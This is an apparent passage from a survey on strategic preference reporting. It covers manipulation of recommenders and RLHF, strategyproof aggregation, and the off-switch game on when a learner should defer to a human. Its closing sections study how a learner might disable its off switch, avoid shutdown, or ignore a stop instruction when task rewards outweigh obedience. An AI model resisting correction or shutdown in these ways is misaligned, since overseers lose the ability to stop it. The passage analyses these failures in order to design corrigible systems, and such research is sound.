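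The assumption that the algorithm maximises engagement is roughly right for many platforms. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, shares and viewing time. But it also quotes Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's remark that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Shirali's equations also work for other goals if the platform's benefit from each interaction replaces listening time. Users would have less steering to do on a platform that gave more weight to their satisfaction.

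The model also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, which is a lot to expect because small mistakes matter. If the woman thought the singer's music was worth 0.9, she would believe she needed a horizon of 10 instead of 5.

Her deliberate self must also be in full control whenever a recommendation appears. If she instead has a present bias of 0.8 and is naive about it, she always plans to start refusing next time, like the naive person who kept putting off the report, because the calm music she would gain by refusing now feels worth slightly less than 0.8. She therefore never refuses, however long her horizon is.

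### Hiding what one likes

Shirali considers only two kinds of content and leaves out content that everyone enjoys. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that such content creates a different problem, even if users have no harmful impulses and the platform's goals match theirs exactly.

Suppose most users of a video platform like football and film trailers, while a minority like chess and film trailers. The platform shows new users a mixture of videos, assumes they choose the ones they like, and then settles on one kind of video for each user. In an equilibrium of this game, the football fans have no need to choose strategically, but the chess fans skip film trailers they would enjoy, because watching them might make the platform mistake them for football fans. The chess fans also watch chess videos they don't like.

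Each chess fan who exaggerates makes the problem worse for the others, because the platform starts to predict that chess fans will watch every chess video. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the whole group stopped.

One remedy is for the platform to promise to ignore whether people watch film trailers. Chess fans could then watch trailers without affecting their recommendations, but the platform would have less evidence about their tastes and might make worse recommendations later. The platform could also give minority tastes extra weight or change the mix of videos it shows new users.

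Hiding what one likes can also benefit both the user and the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which a user avoids clicking on a few unusual comedy videos they enjoy, because the clicks would mislead the platform about their general taste.

### Do people steer on purpose?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people in two five-minute listening sessions. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they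 listened. A third group got no such information. In reality, the player chose every song at random, so differences in the songs couldn't explain differences in behaviour.

People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it tracked their listening time. The listening-time group also rated about three fewer songs than people who got no information, even though their instructions didn't mention ratings. This makes it less likely that participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

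Expecting recommendations also led participants to rate 3.6 more songs and skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to provide more feedback. The effect on ratings was larger for people who use music recommendations several times a week (4.7 more songs) than for people who use them rarely (1.5). This difference fits with people steering more when they have more to gain later, though the experiment didn't measure how far ahead anyone was thinking.

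When Cen and colleagues asked about behaviour outside the experiment, about 47% of the answers described deliberately steering recommendations. ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied considerably between runs, so this figure is rough. Some people said they used private browsing or separate accounts to keep certain videos from affecting their recommendations. One participant had "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk.

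Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their feed, most often by watching what they wanted to see more of or by using likes and follows. About 30% said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode. Some of them worried that these videos would fill their feed, but others wanted to watch things they found embarrassing, which has more to do with privacy than with steering.

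*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) is more sceptical and expects most users to behave non-strategically and reason very little about how the system will respond. The two views are partly compatible, because liking a song to get more of the same takes far less thought than working out an equilibrium with millions of other users. Cen and colleagues also told participants what the algorithm was tracking, whereas users of real platforms have to guess. They didn't test whether steering led to better recommendations.

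None of this shows that people can steer against their own impulses. Cen and colleagues distinguish the behaviour they studied from the inner conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and someone who rates more songs in a five-minute session isn't resisting much temptation. Shirali's paper is purely theoretical, so the critical horizon of 5 is a prediction. Testing it would require measuring people's patience as well as what they really want.

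People also try to steer chatbots. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed online posts by users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and found 1,441 posts (6.4% of the total) about training a chatbot to play its character properly. Users wrote sample dialogue, avoided one-sentence replies and edited the chatbot's answers, hoping the next ones would be closer to what they wanted. Editing, like Shirali's button, lets them correct the chatbot without ending a conversation they are enjoying. But these users wanted a more convincing character, while Shirali is concerned with people who would be better off with a shorter conversation. His example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by agreeing with them, at the expense of their progress. A user who edited its answers to be more agreeable would make this problem worse.

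## Several people reporting preferences strategically

When one policy serves many people who disagree about what it should do, each of them can gain by misleading the learner. In the signalling games, patients and shoppers tried to outwit a learner whose interests differed from theirs. Here the raters compete with one another, so they may report dishonestly even to a learner built only to serve them all.

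### Three raters and one number

Suppose three raters decide how long a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 8. If they report honestly and the learner averages their reports, the result is 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise it to 5.67 by reporting 10. If the rater who wants 2 responds by reporting 0, the average returns to 5, but a learner that took the reports literally would infer that two of the three raters held extreme views.

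In other groups the exaggerations don't cancel. If 70% of a large group want 7.1 and the rest want 0, the average wish is about 5. Once everyone exaggerates, the reports are 10 and 0, and their average is 7. Renault and Trannoy calculate that when the average wish is in the middle of the scale, strategic reports in a large group shift the result by at most roughly a fifth of the scale, so this example is close to the worst case. The shift is limited because reports can't go past the ends of the scale. If they could, the rater who wants 8 could report 17 and get exactly 8.

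Now suppose the learner uses the median, the middle report. The rater who wants 8 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median is still 5, and reporting below 5 would only lower it. Likewise, the rater who wants 2 can't lower the median by reporting less, and reporting above 5 would only raise it. The third rater already gets the result they want. No rater can do better by lying, whatever the others report, so the median is strategyproof. This depends on single-peaked preferences, meaning each rater has one favourite value and likes a result less the further it is from that value on either side.

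Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness as the average when it pools demonstrations from several people. A common version looks for a reward function whose best policy matches the average features of the demonstrations. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that a demonstrator can quickly compute the most misleading demonstration, which amounts to exaggerating how much they like or dislike something.

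### How one rater can mislead RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model k raters who each compare n pairs of answers. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity and warmth:

reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

Each rater's weights θ are private. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers every question as someone with those weights would, including the random errors. The learner's objective is to find the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

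Kleine Buening and colleagues need only one example of a rater benefiting from a lie to show that an existing method is not strategyproof. In it, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| Answer | Brevity rater | Warmth rater | True total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
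| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The brevity rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. This lowers the learner's estimate of answer A's value to them to zero, so the learner picks B and the rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

A single rater who lies can do far more damage. Suppose ten raters each value answer A at 0.99, and an eleventh values it at 0. Answer B is worth 0.1 to the eleventh rater and nothing to the others, and it is full of emojis, which none of the raters care about. The eleventh rater falsely reports the largest weight on emojis that the learner accepts. If that weight is 10 and B scores 0.995 on emojis, B appears to be worth 9.95 to this rater, slightly more than the 9.9 that A is worth to the other ten combined. The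 learner therefore picks B, and the true total value falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to all of the available reward. But the example works only because the honest raters have mild preferences. If they felt as strongly about A as the scale allows, one liar couldn't outweigh them.

### The price of strategyproofness

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if voters may rank the candidates in any order, a voting rule without randomness is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship or at most two of the candidates can ever win. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule with randomness must be a lottery over rules of roughly these two kinds.

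Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these theorems to RLHF by treating each possible answer as a candidate. Any strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, with the same restrictions. These restrictions can lead to a much worse choice of answer. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the rest. Another answer is everybody's second choice and is worth 0.99 to each. Choosing this compromise gives a total of 9.9, while a rule that follows one rater gives about 1. A rule that fixes two possible answers in advance will usually leave out the compromise.

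A strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Following a randomly chosen rater achieves at least that share if no answer has a negative reward for anyone. The worst case requires raters who agree on almost nothing except their second choice. If they mostly wanted the same thing, always following one rater would work well for all of them.

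### Restrictions, payments and costly lies

The theorem does not apply to the median because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings. This exception may not hold when several quantities are linked. Suppose three raters divide a budget between three projects, and each rater picks a different pair of projects and gives half the budget to each. The median for every project is half the budget, so the medians add up to 150%. Dietrich and List prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) that when three or more issues constrain one another in this way, no strategyproof rule can accept all consistent reports, always return a consistent result, treat raters equally and stay neutral between two rival positions.

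The learner can also discourage strategic reports by charging each rater for the loss their report causes the others. In the example of brevity and warmth, the lie leaves the warmth rater 0.5 worse off, so the brevity rater would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes fine-tuning schemes based on this idea, as well as older methods that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

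Having to live with the direct results of a choice can also deter people from lying about their preferences. Someone who makes tea they don't want, to influence a shared robot, then has to drink it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, they have no reason to mislead the learner. When three people vote on three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth if voters care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the group's decision. A rater who clicks on one of two answers usually has no such deterrent.

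### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that needs no payments:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights behind the rater's answers with high probability.
3. Take one point from each region and find the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
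4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the emoji example, ten of the eleven raters give emojis no weight, so the median weight is zero whatever the eleventh claims. With enough data, the learner picks answer A.

The proof assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, so the achievable feature averages form a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on whether its median weight is positive or negative. Each feature becomes a separate vote between more and less, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to votes between two options. The features of real answers can seldom be adjusted independently, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

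Even with this assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater gains no more from lying than

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features. The coverage coefficient κ is small when the rater's comparisons vary along every feature direction that some policy could exploit. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF require good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead the learner to any policy. Raters can't make κ worse by lying, because it depends on the questions, not the answers. With a hundred times as many comparisons per rater, the bound falls to about a tenth.

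If raters are honest, or follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the policy's shortfall from the best average reward is at most

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × coverage of the best policy

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. The algorithm therefore converges to the best policy only if the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each would need to make about a hundred times as many comparisons just to keep the second term from growing.

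The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which happens when preferences are symmetrical but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give emojis a weight of −1 and 40% give them a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so the best policy uses emojis, but the median is −1 no matter how many raters there are.

### Voting on each question

Later work avoids the box assumption by voting on questions instead of features. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a model that will face a known mix of questions, each with two possible answers. They prove that deciding each question by a vote is strategyproof if extra support for an answer never counts against it. The votes don't record how strongly people feel, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. One strategyproof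 rule is to pick a rater at random for each question and use that rater's answer.

They also show that ordinary RLHF, trained on the same mix of questions, has the same effect on everyone's reward, on average, as copying a random rater's label for each question. It is therefore strategyproof if raters never make mistakes. If raters make Boltzmann errors, a rater with a mild preference sometimes picks the answer they like less, and could gain influence by always picking the one they prefer.

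This doesn't contradict the earlier counterexamples. In those, the learner adds up estimated rewards and always gives the answer with the highest total, so a lie about one feature can change which answer it gives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns of manipulation, noting that pooling labels from raters with hidden differences works like a Borda count, in which candidates earn points for every rival ranked below them. Voters can then help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

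Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the relative loss from following a random rater has no upper limit when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, including comparisons of language-model answers by 2,387 people. These tests assumed the recorded choices were honest, so they measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule but not how much lying the rule prevents.

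*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses reputation instead. Workers report, for example, whether a road is congested. The platform later checks their reports against traffic sensors and gives more weight to accurate workers. Hao and Duan prove that workers who want influence then do best by reporting honestly. Compared with always trusting the best worker, the platform's total loss grows only with the square root of time, whereas with the median it grows in proportion to time. The method tolerates limited errors in the checks, but it doesn't work for questions of taste, which have no correct answer to check against.

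Some shared systems give people no reason to lie about their preferences. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties whose preferences repeatedly shape a model's output, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting them.

### Mistakes and lies in the same data

A learner can't reliably distinguish errors from manipulation from a rater's choices alone. A rater who nearly always picks the shorter of two answers may have a strong preference and a low β, or a weak preference and a high β. They may also have a weak preference and a low β, and be exaggerating the preference. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a rater who lies is by definition indistinguishable from an honest rater with different weights.

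A strategyproof method doesn't have to distinguish lies from mistakes, because it removes the reason to lie. But the guarantee for the pessimistic median assumes that errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β. A wrong β should do little harm with enough data and independently adjustable features, since it rescales a rater's weights without changing their signs. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because if most raters fall for flattery, the median rater does too. A rater who knows they fall for flattery might deliberately choose the blunter answer, which would be a misreport under the model even though it corrects a mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out raters who change individual answers afterwards, because this would make manipulation hard to distinguish from correcting noise.

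Dietrich and List show when the median is accurate despite honest mistakes about facts. If raters err independently, and each is less than 50% likely to overestimate and less than 50% likely to underestimate, the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows. A bias that most raters share violates these conditions.

### What people do under each rule

Evidence that real annotators act strategically is mostly indirect. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied about their background to qualify for better-paid work. Fickinger and colleagues point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist comments within a day of its 2016 release. In neither case did paid annotators mislabel comparisons to steer a model towards their own preferences.

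A laboratory experiment shows more clearly how people respond to the rules themselves. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 people vote in groups of five on how to divide a budget between three projects. The researchers assigned each person a preferred division and paid them more the closer the result came to it, so they could identify every misreport.

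When the result was the average of the votes, only about 6% of votes were honest. Among people who didn't know the others' preferences, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. In groups that used medians, scaled to fit the budget, 19% of votes were honest. The difference suggests that some of the lying was strategic.

Scaling the medians made it possible to profit from lying in some rounds, but nobody found a way to do so. Most participants still misreported their preferences, although honesty was usually among their best options. Many of these lies didn't change the result, and some participants said they were trying to irritate the others. A learner that treated individual reports as honest because its rule gave little reason to lie would have been wrong about most of these people. Even so, the scaled median led to better group decisions than averaging did,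 with payoffs 18% higher on average.

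## When the learner should act and when it should ask a fallible person

Even a careful learner will sometimes infer someone's preferences wrongly, so it may do better to announce its plan and let the person veto it. But people also make mistakes about what to veto. To decide whether to ask, the learner therefore has to infer both what the person wants and how reliably they choose it.

### The off-switch game

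*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once (perhaps by disabling its off switch), switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, as in an assistance game.

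A person who never errs stops the robot only when U, the plan's value to that person, is negative. Waiting for the person's decision therefore earns U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, so even a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good should wait. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it is equally likely to strike whether the plan is good or bad, so the robot should protect itself from it.

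If the robot is certain of U, the value of its action to the person, waiting for the person's decision can't improve the outcome, and any chance that the person errs makes the expected outcome worse. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

### Past choices as a message

In the off-switch game, the robot's belief about U is given. Benavoli and colleagues instead derive it from the person's choices. This turns the problem into a signalling game in which the person's message is a set of past choices, and they look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In their example, someone has chosen a risotto with 6.5 units of butter over one with 3.5, and one with 3.5 over one with 8.5. The learner fits a probability distribution over all the curves that could relate butter to enjoyment.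 For any new recipe, this gives a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, for how much better it is than the usual one. The learner can then cook the new recipe, cook the usual one, or propose the new one and accept the person's answer.

Suppose the person says yes if U + e is positive, where U is now the true improvement and e is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the learner's beliefs about U and e both follow bell curves, so does its belief about the person's judgement, U + e. That curve has mean m and standard deviation t = √(s² + σ²), and

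value of deferring = m × Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) × φ(m/t)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. φ(z) is the height of that curve at z, which equals exp(−z²/2) / √(2π).

The first term is the average improvement times the chance of a yes. The second is the benefit of the person's tendency to accept good recipes and reject bad ones. For every unit by which the judgement exceeds m, the learner should expect U to exceed m by only s²/t² units, because the rest is error. Averaged over all cases, with vetoes counted as 0, the excess in the judgement comes to t × φ(m/t), and multiplying the two gives the second term. (Benavoli and colleagues give each recipe its own error, so the error variance counts twice in their formula.)

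Let m be 1 and s be 2. Cooking the new recipe without asking is then worth 1 on average, but there is a 31% chance the person will like it less than the usual one.

| σ | Chance of a yes | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 1.40 | Ask |
| 2 | 64% | 1.17 | Ask |
| 3.3 | 60% | 1.00 | Either |
| 4 | 59% | 0.94 | Act |
| Unlimited | 50% | 0.50 | Act |

The advantage of asking over acting is the second term of the formula minus m times the chance of a veto. The amount subtracted is what the learner would lose if vetoes were random. For an error-free person, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.31, or about 0.40. At a σ of 4, it is 0.35 − 0.41, or −0.06. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the same split holds for other patterns of error.

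Boltzmann errors lead to a simpler rule. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the learner should defer exactly when

|m| ≤ β × s² / 2

where β is the rationality parameter (they use the same letter for its inverse). In the example, the learner should ask anyone whose β is at least 0.5. If more data reduced s to 1 and left m unchanged, the threshold would rise to 2, and at an s of 0.5 it would be 8. A learner that keeps learning about someone will therefore gradually stop asking them, even if they are as reliable as ever.

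Many machine-learning models give only a single estimate, which amounts to setting s to 0. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made 30 noisy choices, and a learner with a single estimate never deferred. Learners that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and how precisely they calculated it made little difference. An ordinary RLHF reward model also gives a single estimate, so a learner that used one in this calculation would never defer to a fallible person.

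### The cost of misjudging human error

A learner that assumes a σ of 4 for someone who never errs acts without asking and forgoes 0.40. If it instead assumes that someone with a σ of 4 never errs, it asks and loses 0.06. It would lose 0.50 by asking if the person's answers were completely random. An error in σ causes no loss when the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the 3.3 threshold, so a rough estimate may be good enough.

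The scale of the person's preferences doesn't matter here either, but the learner needs to know how reliably the person vetoes. Past choices may be a poor guide to this if the person had plenty of time to make them and now has five seconds to answer.

Systematic mistakes are harder to allow for. Suppose someone judges recipes without random error but undervalues every recipe they haven't tried by 3 because they dislike change. They accept only 16% of proposals, and deferring to them is worth 0.64. Their choices between familiar recipes wouldn't reveal this bias, so a learner might estimate that σ is near 0 and expect deferring to be worth 1.40.

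The smoker who wants to quit is a harder case. If she vetoes a proposal to throw out her cigarettes, the learner needs a normative assumption to decide whether the veto is an error.

### Honesty, interruptions and proposals

Benavoli and colleagues mention a possible exception to the rule that people have no reason to lie to a learner that shares their goals. Someone may know in advance that a temporary error will make them favour the usual recipe, although they would enjoy the new one more. They could then mislead the learner into thinking the usual one is better. Benavoli and colleagues call this the person's best action, but that is true only according to the mistaken judgement. To satisfy their true preferences, the person would do better to exaggerate how much they like the new recipe, so that the learner cooks it without asking. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best over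 repeated interactions but leave the proof to later work.

Asking also takes up the person's time. If an interruption lowers the payoff by 0.2, the learner should still ask an error-free person, since asking gains it 0.40 before that deduction, but not someone with a σ of 2, where it gains only 0.17. A learner that is certain what the person wants will never ask if asking carries any penalty, even if the person never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their veto shouldn't penalise the learner for sending messages. The calculation leaves out that the person's answer can improve the learner's later decisions.

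The learner must also decide what to propose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) compares several rules for this. One rule, called corporate, picks the proposal the person is most likely to accept. Between the recipe in the table and a safe one with an m of 0.5 and an s of 0.1, it would pick the safe one, which an error-free person almost always accepts. But proposing the safe recipe is worth only 0.50 to that person, while proposing the recipe in the table is worth 1.40. Another rule picks the proposal with the highest value of deferring, which accounts for whether a fallible person can recognise an improvement.

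### Options the person cannot compare

A person may hesitate because two options are good in different ways. Suppose a buttery risotto beats a light one by 3 on taste and loses by 2 on health. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone who has to choose weighs the two considerations slightly differently each time. If the weight on taste averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person chooses the buttery risotto whenever the weight is above 0.4, which happens 84% of the time. If the buttery risotto were better on both counts, they would choose it every time.

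A learner that assumes a single reward function will treat the other 16% of choices as mistakes, although the person made none. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to the person. This could affect RLHF, where raters usually have to pick one of two answers even if one is kinder and the other more accurate.

The proposed remedy is to let people say they can't compare two options, and to infer a separate reward function for each consideration. Deferring to a person who never errs is then never dominated, meaning no other option is better on every count. This result is weaker than the earlier one because it leaves open whether the learner should ask or act when each is better in one respect. The model also assumes that the person keeps the usual recipe unless the new one is clearly better, so they would veto whichever risotto, buttery or light, wasn't their usual dish.

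A person may also be unable to compare two options because they are nearly the same. If the learner already knows which is slightly better, it shouldn't ask someone who can't tell.

### When the learner's beliefs are wrong

The learner calculates the value of deferring by averaging over its own beliefs, so if those beliefs are bad, it can calculate correctly and still make the wrong decision. Suppose s should be 2, but the learner is overconfident and uses 0.5. For a person with a σ of 2, it calculates that deferring is worth 0.73, so it acts, but deferring is actually worth 1.17. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Ryan Carey that a learner with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can refuse correction even inside an assistance game. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both sides know the prior, but acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

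A designer could make the learner overstate its uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the learner defer more and produced worse results, especially when the learner had many actions to choose from. The learner was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a learner with other ways to find out what the person wants could disable its off switch, gather that information and decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a learner might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

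Even a perfectly rational person can veto the wrong thing if they lack information. A cook who hasn't noticed that the cream has spoiled may reject a sensible substitute. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each side has private information, the learner's best policy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the learner defer less. Agrawal and colleagues prove that learners that would each defer on their own also defer as a group if the values of their actions add up, but may not if the actions interact.

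### A fixed duty to defer

People most need a veto when the learner is wrong about them, but that is also when it may calculate that it should ignore the veto. This is the main argument for requiring the learner always to obey a person's instruction to stop, even when it disagrees. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to a learner that is already trying to serve the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to make a system accept shutdown whatever its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of built-in utilities can guarantee deference in a version of the off-switch game with private information.

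A large bonus for obeying doesn't guarantee that the learner obeys. If obeying is worth 100 and each finished task is worth 3, a learner with 34 tasks left gains by ignoring the instruction. With an infinite bonus, every option that obeys would have the same infinite value, so the learner couldn't tell a good task from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the instruction lexical priority. The learner first compares its options on whether they obey the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

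They warn that such rankings work badly for vaguer rules. A strict rule against killing anyone would stop a robot from ever driving, because every journey carries some risk. An instruction to stop is clearer, but their solution assumes that people never give it by mistake, and the toddler in the car does.

The expected-value objection to a fixed duty is that it makes the learner obey vetoes it has good reason to think are mistakes. Obeying someone who vetoes at random loses half of m on average, which is 0.5 in the risotto example but 10 if m is 20. The learner also doesn't need a fixed duty to allow for doubts about its estimate of human error. Suppose it thinks σ is probably 4 but might be 0. Asking loses 0.06 if σ is 4 and gains 0.40 if σ is 0, so the learner should ask if it thinks there is at least a 14% chance that σ is 0.

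This answers only part of the objection, because the 14% threshold is useful only if the learner's probabilities are sound. A learner that is wrongly certain that people are unreliable will still ignore them. Designers who distrust those probabilities have a reason to decide in advance that the learner must stop when told. How much harm this rule could do depends on what happens when the learner stops. The off-switch game sets the value of stopping at 0, which is reasonable if the learner is making a risotto but not if it is driving a car on a motorway. As Benavoli and colleagues note, an aircraft's autopilot can safely switch off if a qualified pilot is present, and other systems need a safe state to fall back on. Where a safe state exists, a mistaken instruction to stop does little harm, so the case for a fixed duty to obey is stronger.
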